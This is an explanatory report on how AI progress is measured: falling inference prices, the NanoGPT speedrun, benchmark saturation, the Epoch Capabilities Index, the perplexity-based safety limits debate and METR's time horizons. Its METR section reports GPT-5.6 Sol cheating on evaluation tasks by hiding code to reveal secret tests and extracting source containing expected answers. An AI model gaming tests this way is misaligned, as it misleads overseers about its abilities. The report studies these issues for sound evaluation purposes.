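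### Cheaper to train, cheaper to run and cheaper to buy

Training efficiency concerns the compute used once to make a model, but running the model takes more compute for every question. Developers often trade some efficiency in one for efficiency in the other. Patel and Han note that leading models train on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for their size, which wastes training compute but produces a smaller model that costs less to run. Reasoning models make the opposite trade. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the shift to reasoning improved models about as much as using 10× the training compute would, but each answer takes much more compute to produce.

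The price adds two more factors:

price per question = tokens per answer × FLOP per token × cost of a FLOP × markup

The price of a given capability can fall because answers use fewer tokens (words or parts of words), models get smaller, chips get cheaper or sellers accept less profit.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year, halving every 3.2 months. Chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, so if that gain reached customers in full, the other three factors would account for the remaining 8.7×.

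In the best-known example, the price fell much faster than the average of 13× a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score just under 18 months later for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or about 80× a year. At the average rate, the price would have fallen to about 0.6 cents, some 16 times the actual price.

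Other studies also found that the rate of price decline depends heavily on the test and the score. Epoch AI's earlier *AI inference price trends* found declines of 9× to 900× a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a rate equivalent to about 64× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives 5× to 10× a year for a range of benchmarks and cites much more uneven results for the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests.

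| What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on AIME 2024, via *The Price of Progress* | 3.2× |
| A score on a range of benchmarks, *The Price of Progress* | 5× to 10× |
| A score on five benchmarks, Roodman | 13× |
| A correct answer on MATH 500, via *The Price of Progress* | 24.5× |
| GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions, Epoch AI | 40× |
| 75% on GPQA Diamond, from Roodman and Bye's prices | About 80× |

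The choice of threshold affects how steeply the price appears to fall. The first model to reach a high score is often expensive and produces long answers. Once others know the score is possible, they can develop a smaller model to reach it, and the price drops steeply. The price has less room to fall for a score that cheap models reached long ago. Anyone who picks a striking example afterward will also tend to pick one of the steepest drops.

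Prices also fall in jumps when new models come out. Suppose the price drops tenfold on the same day each year. A period slightly longer than a year can include two drops and show a 100-fold fall, while one slightly shorter can include none. An average over many scores and dates, like Roodman's, is a better basis for a forecast. The forecast still depends heavily on the rate, since over two years a price would fall 25-fold at 5× a year, 169-fold at 13× and 6,400-fold at 80×.

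### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can count the improvements.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
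| July 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| June 2026 | 1 minute 17 seconds |

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the record time by a factor of 15 in the first eight months and by a factor of 2.3 in the next 17, which is equivalent to 58× and 1.8× per year. The first 20 records each cut the time by about 13% on average, and the next 57 by about 1.3%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the times up to October 2025, and Wang (2026) reported the June record.

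METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that progress in 2024 mostly involved catching up with existing research. Contestants could add published ideas to an old program, which is much easier than inventing new ones. The slowdown that followed is therefore less clear evidence of diminishing returns than it looks, and the later rate is a better guide to the pace of discovery on this one small problem.

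The flat stretch in 2025 was also temporary. Contestants made little progress from January to August, but set new records regularly from September. An S-curve fitted in July 2025 would have seemed to match the data well, but would have wrongly predicted that progress was levelling off.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes nearly all the gain within the contest to needing less arithmetic, and little to running the same arithmetic faster. Running it faster takes a lot of work and always has a ceiling, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. These speedups matter more over the longer period since 2019. METR cites an estimate that training time on fixed hardware has fallen about 700-fold since the original GPT-2, or 2.5× a year, counting both kinds of gain.

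METR also collected records for older kinds of software. The chess program Stockfish has gained an average of about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, became only about 1.4 times faster over four annual releases from 2022 to 2025, although some programs of its type once doubled in speed every year.

### Distillation, tuning, margins and experiments

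Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives an efficiency gain of 33×, even though the two models together took 3% more compute than the larger one alone.

Distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them advance the frontier, because someone has to train the larger model first. This is one reason to keep catch-up rates separate from frontier rates. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives one of the highest catch-up estimates, and a reply argues that this estimate is too high for what the paper tries to measure.

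Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, for example by training it on similar questions. The price of a given score then falls faster than the price of useful work. Ho can't say how much lower the estimates should be as a result, but guesses only slightly, since models that improve on tests also improve somewhat elsewhere. Testing old and new models on unpublished tasks would be a good check.

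Prices can also fall because sellers cut their profit margins. If the cost of an answer falls fivefold while the seller's price drops from four times cost to 1.25 times cost, the price falls 16-fold. A seller can make that margin cut only once, so a trend that includes it can't continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes part of the price decline to stronger competition. But the same review found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Someone who runs a model at home pays no markup to its developer, so much of the decline must come from efficiency gains, with or without distillation.

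Past efficiency gains came while labs' compute for experiments was growing every year. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, so researchers need large runs to tell which ones work. If experimental compute grew more slowly, efficiency would probably improve more slowly too, unless researchers learned more from each experiment.

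Small gains can already take many experiments. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents did about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H200s and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. An average run took 1.4 chip-hours, so the improvement would have to be used in about half a million runs of that size to save as much compute as the search used. But a 2% saving on a $500 million training run would be worth $10 million if the improvement still worked at that scale.

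## Benchmark scores and capability indices

People mostly judge what AI models can do by their benchmark scores. A percentage score follows an S-curve even when ability rises at a constant rate, so the curve's shape is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

### How steady progress becomes an S-curve

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human exams, separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. The chance of a right answer is

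P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

Suppose that every question on a test has a = 1 and the same difficulty, and that the best model's ability rises by 1.1 each year.

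| Year | θ − b | Score | Gain in percentage points | Right answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.4 | 1.2% | | 1/81 |
| 1 | −3.3 | 3.6% | 2.4 | 1/27 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 10% | 6.4 | 1/9 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 25% | 15 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 75% | 25 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 90% | 15 | 9 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 27 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 81 |

The score nearly triples in each of the first two years, which looks exponential, then gains less than nine points in total over the last two, which looks like a plateau. Ability rises by the same amount every year. Because P/(1 − P) = e^(a(θ − b)), the logarithm of the ratio in the last column also rises by a constant amount, about 1.1 a year, so the ratio itself roughly triples each year.

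The climb from 10% to 90% takes four years here. With a = 2 it would take two, with no change in the models.

Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve. If the difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, the score rises almost in a straight line through the middle. If they fall into two clumps, the score can level off for a while near the middle. Suppose half the questions have b = −3 and the other half b = 3. As ability goes from −1 to 1, the score rises only from 45% to 55%. If every question had b = 0, it would rise from 27% to 73%.

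### MMLU and FrontierMath from release to saturation

MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, came out in 2020. The scores below come from the newsletter Understanding AI. The last column shows them corrected for guessing, which earns 25%, and for errors in roughly 6.5% of the questions, which put the practical ceiling near 93.5%. Epoch AI makes the same kind of correction in its WeirdML index by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the achievable range.

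| Model | Year of score | Score | Right answers per wrong one, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% | 20 |

The raw score gained less than four points in the last two steps, but the corrected ratio rose by about half each time. That is weak evidence of steady progress, because the ratio depends heavily on the ceiling. GPT-4.1's ratio would be 14 with a ceiling of 95% and 36 with one of 92%. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

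FrontierMath went through the same cycle much faster. When Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of its problems. The top score reached 40.7% at the end of 2025 and, as Todd reported, 94% by September 2026. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last remaining problem in Tier 4, the hardest group. With that, AI systems had collectively solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, which is easier than one system solving them all in a single attempt.

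### What a plateau can mean

A benchmark score can level off because models already answer nearly every question correctly, because some questions are faulty, or because models have reached a real limit. Examining the questions they still get wrong helps to distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Remaining failures | Scores on new, harder questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Finished test | Few, and different from one attempt to the next | Start low and rise |
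| Faulty questions | Strong models often agree on an answer that differs from the key | Start low and rise |
| Real limit | Sound questions that every model keeps failing | Stay low |

Experts have to check for faulty questions by working through the failed ones by hand. A score well above the ceiling that such an audit finds is suspicious, because a model can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it or by having seen the key.

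Results on new problems suggest that FrontierMath has little room left to measure progress. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on new research problems, gave five systems 24 hours each to solve ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, an academic program that directs the same model through a longer search, solved nine. Both scores were two higher than in the previous batch. Ten problems are too few to measure a growth rate, and two more right answers could come from luck or an easier batch. But the system built on Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, solved none, so the problems still separate strong systems from weaker ones.

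Epoch AI's next test, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so it has no answer key. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. Computer checking removes most disputes about grading, but using open problems makes a real limit harder to recognize. If scores stall at 60%, nobody will know whether the remaining problems are slightly too hard for the models or far beyond what anyone can solve.

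### One scale from many tests

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare models from 2022 and 2026, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many of them. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, using the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't need a score on every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks have models in common.

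Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test, model B scores 90% on the old test and 25% on a new one, and model C scores 75% on the new one. If both tests have a = 1, B's ability is 2.2 above the old test's difficulty and 1.1 below the new test's, so the new test is 3.3 harder. C's ability is 1.1 above the new test's difficulty and so 4.4 above A's, though A and C never took the same test. C would score about 99% on the old test, which is too close to the ceiling to measure its lead.

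The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an earlier version of the scale, it put the average annual improvement at about 0.6 units. Because the zero point is arbitrary, percentage growth in the index is meaningless. A rise from 150 to 164 is 9%, but subtracting 100 from every score would make the same rise 28%.

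Differences between scores are meaningful within the statistical model that produces them. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A gain as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 takes 17 months at the faster rate and over three years at the slower one.

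Recent scores fit the trend line. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The top score rose by 12 points in about ten months. But Gemini's interval is as wide as half a year of progress, so comparing two models can't show whether the pace has changed.

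The date of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and estimated that progress became 90% faster. The straight-line trend since then covers only about two years, and Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves could not rule out steady acceleration.

### Why exponential inputs can give a straight line

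Each year, compute for the largest training runs has grown 5× and the index has gained a fixed number of points. Scaling laws may explain this, because the removable loss (the part above the floor, E) falls as a power of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts this loss by 20%, it falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 as compute grows 10×, 100×, 1,000× and 10,000×. Each further cut is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute.

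Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the logarithm of the removable loss by the same amount. If ability rises in proportion to that fall, each tenfold increase also adds the same amount of ability. So when compute grows by a constant factor each year, ability would rise by a constant amount each year. If compute grew only linearly, ability would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

By the same reasoning, slower growth in inputs would make the line less steep but not flat. With algorithmic efficiency growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving 1.49× a year, effective compute would grow 4.5× a year, and the slope would fall to ln 4.5 / ln 15, or about 55%, of its old value. It would fall further if efficiency gains slowed too.

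Efficiency can be the larger part of the input. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025.

Scaling laws can't easily explain the jump from 6 points a year to 14. If effective compute growing 15× a year gives 6 points, 14 points would require growth of about 550× a year. More likely, developers found a second source of ability in reinforcement learning, on which they had previously spent little.

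Prediction error is also only loosely related to test scores. On a multiple-choice question, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 30% to 35% but also raise that of a wrong answer from 40% to 45%, so it still gets the question wrong. The scaling law for loss therefore predicts loss much better than it predicts the score on any particular benchmark.

### Capability has no natural unit

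Test results show which of two models is better, but how much better depends on the choice of scale. For example, replacing each ECI score s with 2^(s/14) keeps every model's rank but turns a line that rises 14 points a year into a curve that doubles every year. Another formula that keeps the same ranking would make progress level off.

The index gets its scale from the assumption that scores are a logistic function σ of ability. On any benchmark, going from 50% to 75% then takes as much extra ability as going from 75% to 90%. Other S-shaped functions might fit the scores about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Even with σ, a linear rise in ability is also exponential growth in the ratio of right to wrong answers. On a test with a discrimination of 0.2 per ECI point, a gain of 14 points a year multiplies that ratio by e^2.8, or about 16, each year.

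Rescaling scores doesn't change the date on which a model reaches a given level, or a lag measured in months. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of roughly four months between open-weight and closed models across general benchmarks, according to First Proof. That lag would be the same on an exponential scale.

A sudden change of slope is also hard to remove by rescaling. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and after the break by the same factor, so a change from 6 to 14 remains a 2.3× increase. A kink in the scale could still produce the break. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. If those tests separate reasoning models unusually sharply, or give more weight to their strengths, part of the speed-up could come from the tests. The choice of tests does affect the ranking. GPT-6 Astra has the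 record score on Epoch AI's mathematics index, 170, but its 164 on the software index is below Fable 5.1's 167.

Another response is to tie ability to something that already has a unit, such as human working time, which METR's time horizons use. But a task that takes a person twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability. If the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty, then an exponentially growing time horizon and linearly growing ability are two descriptions of the same progress.

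Capability could also be measured in money. What customers pay for a better model directly measures its worth to them, but it also depends on competition and on how well they have learned to use the model. It may be exactly the right measure for questions about jobs or profits, although it isn't a general unit of intelligence.

### The perplexity exchange

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that needs no exam questions (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to agree on limits based partly on this measure and not to cross them until their methods for monitoring AI had caught up.

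The measurement uses the base model, which has been pretrained on text but has not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A token given a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and one given 10% contributes 2.30.

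overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the right token (the geometric mean).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
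| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

A rise from 40% to 47% seems small for the gap between GPT-4's abilities and groundbreaking mathematics. Prediction loss has a definite unit, but equal reductions in loss don't correspond to equal gains in what people care about.

The log-perplexity trend also bends at a different date from the ECI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's published models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five months at the new one. The new rate is estimated from less than a year of data.

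Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. When AI progress accelerated therefore depends on the measure used. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, while the loss was nearly flat. The loss began to fall quickly in 2026, but the ECI stayed close to its straight-line trend.

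Part of the flat stretch might come from a change in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for it. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01. Without a correction, the switch would hide real progress. The test text is also small and comes from OpenAI's own code, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of writing.

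The floor E is unknown, which also makes improvements in loss hard to interpret. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how predictable the text is, and that small improvements close to the floor could mean large gains in ability. If E were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove a quarter of the loss above the floor. If E were 0.6, it would remove almost half.

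Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected to using loss as a limit, because it leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

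Faisal gives the figures from Kaplan's reply, which come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss have scores that differ by up to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. A limit on loss alone could also push developers toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

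Kaplan would set limits partly by a score for the finished model, such as the ECI. The score's lack of a unit matters less for setting limits than for describing growth. Labs could agree to pause at 170 points without knowing how much capability a point represents, provided that new tests don't change what counts as 170.

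## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in human working time, using how long a task takes people as the measure of its difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to expect length to matter for AI agents, which are models that take many steps on their own with software tools. Agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If an agent has a 1% chance at every step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it has about an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the length, so if the error rate kept falling by the same factor every year, the time horizon would grow exponentially.

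### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. About four people typically attempt each task (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate instead.

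The AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

P = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. It is easier to use when written as the ratio of successes to failures, (h/t)^β.

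For example, suppose a model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its ratio of successes to failures is 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long and the ratio is 1/16 as large, so β = 1. The ratio therefore falls to 1 when tasks are four times as long as the short ones, which puts the 50% horizon at two hours.

| Task length for a person | Successes per failure | Predicted success rate |
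|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 16 | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1/4 | 20% |
| 32 hours | 1/16 | 6% |

With 228 tasks, the points never lie exactly on the curve, so METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

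### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and a model may finish them sooner. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A long run may also consist of many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

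The time a task takes humans is a fairly loose guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon is also a poor measure of the share of jobs that AI could automate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people who post the chart often imply that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. When METR describes a task as taking two hours, it means two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the code might need far less time. The tasks also come mainly from three technical fields, while most jobs involve other people and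 goals that no program can score.

### The growth estimates

The doubling time depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR published both sets of estimates.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth factor, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

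Over two years, horizons would grow 13-fold at the slowest version 1.1 rate and about 300-fold at the fastest. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old results in both calculations, so the agreement in the first row isn't an independent check. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period, and METR gives no interval for it.

To make version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could easily cheat. It also moved to new testing software, which made little difference. The new set of tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.5, released about 32 months later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones, so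 the doubling time fell from about 172 days to 151 even though the models hadn't changed. Across all models since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the same reason.

METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two trends describe slightly different quantities. There is no neutral list of all software tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so the doubling time of 131 days depends on METR's choice of tasks as well as on the models.

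### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 of the task set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14, but by February METR (2026) described it as "nearly saturated". None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, and only five take 16 hours or more.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper bound is 6.5 times the lower bound, which equals about eight months of progress if task length doubles every 89 days. The result therefore gives little indication of whether Mythos was ahead of or behind the trend.

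Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
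|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks, so almost nothing limited the upper end of the curve. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The difference between 11.3 hours and 270 is more than four and a half doublings, so the rule for scoring cheating changed the estimate by as much as a year's progress in the models.

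METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, replaced this overstretched set with one that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about 10× a year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra roughly matched the 80th percentile about a month before the end of the year, though on a different set of tasks. One remaining problem with the measure is that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

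### Few measured times and sensitive curves

METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1. METR calculates that 80% of timed attempts fall within about 3× of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without timing fall within 4×. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, just as the top scorers on an exam include people who guessed well. This inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. A rough statistical correction cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR can't rule out a correction of zero or one nearly twice as large.

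An opposite error arises because METR averages only the successful human attempts, which tends to understate the length of tasks that many people fail. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The net error could therefore make horizons either too long or too short.

A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* warns that a model could gain a much longer horizon by doing well on a handful of long tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, whether through luck or overfitting. On four public RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of the time. These tasks explain almost all of the difference between Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and the seven hours it gets on private tasks alone. Anthropic told METR that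 it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization, so the gain may be real, though it comes from very few tasks.

The logistic curve also distorts the estimates because it gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, when models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tried about ten other methods, and the reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Giving every model the same slope best predicted results withheld from the fit.

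Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in time horizon represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. They reanalyzed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, and rises almost steadily outside that range. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the kind METR uses.

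Leading models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so some of the growth in those years took little improvement in ability. But the flat stretch doesn't explain the whole speed-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours just under a year later, a doubling about every 97 days. With the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is still 118 days. Nguyen and Fithian question how much improvement a given jump in horizon represents, but they don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

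### An even chance is a low bar

Employers would rarely keep someone who failed half their assignments, so the horizon at higher reliability matters too. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. In the simple model with a constant chance of error at each step, it would be about a third. Part of the difference comes from failures on very short tasks. If METR treats every task under 15 minutes as solved, the 50% horizon is nine hours and the 80% horizon is more than two hours, or about a quarter as long. The rest of the difference probably arises because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length.

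METR replies that it expects higher levels of reliability to show a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. That follows if β stays the same from one model to the next, since the ratio between the horizons then never changes, but not if newer models get better at hard tasks faster than they stop failing easy ones.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. If the grading program wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers at every task length, even a perfect model would score only 98% and so have no 99% horizon.

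### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a program can grade them. Real work is often vaguer, and METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents also scored substantially lower when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

Data from inside the companies suggest that models' horizons on real work are much shorter than their benchmark scores imply. According to Faisal, Naam puts the horizon at 80% reliability at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compares these with horizons 33 to 41 times as long, which were inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured in METR's own tests. Naam also responds to the objection that some assigned tasks may be impossible. This objection matters more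 at 80% reliability than at 50%, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon on that work.

If the gap stays at 33×, it only delays progress on real work by five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days per doubling. A growing gap would be more serious because task length on real work would also double more slowly. Faisal reports Naam's finding that the gap had roughly tripled since June, but that covers only a few months.

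METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, which supports the idea of a delay. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent could do a week of programming but only minutes of some other kind of work, with both horizons growing at similar rates. The tasks in those other fields can still be scored, so the evidence doesn't show what happens in work where success is a matter of opinion.

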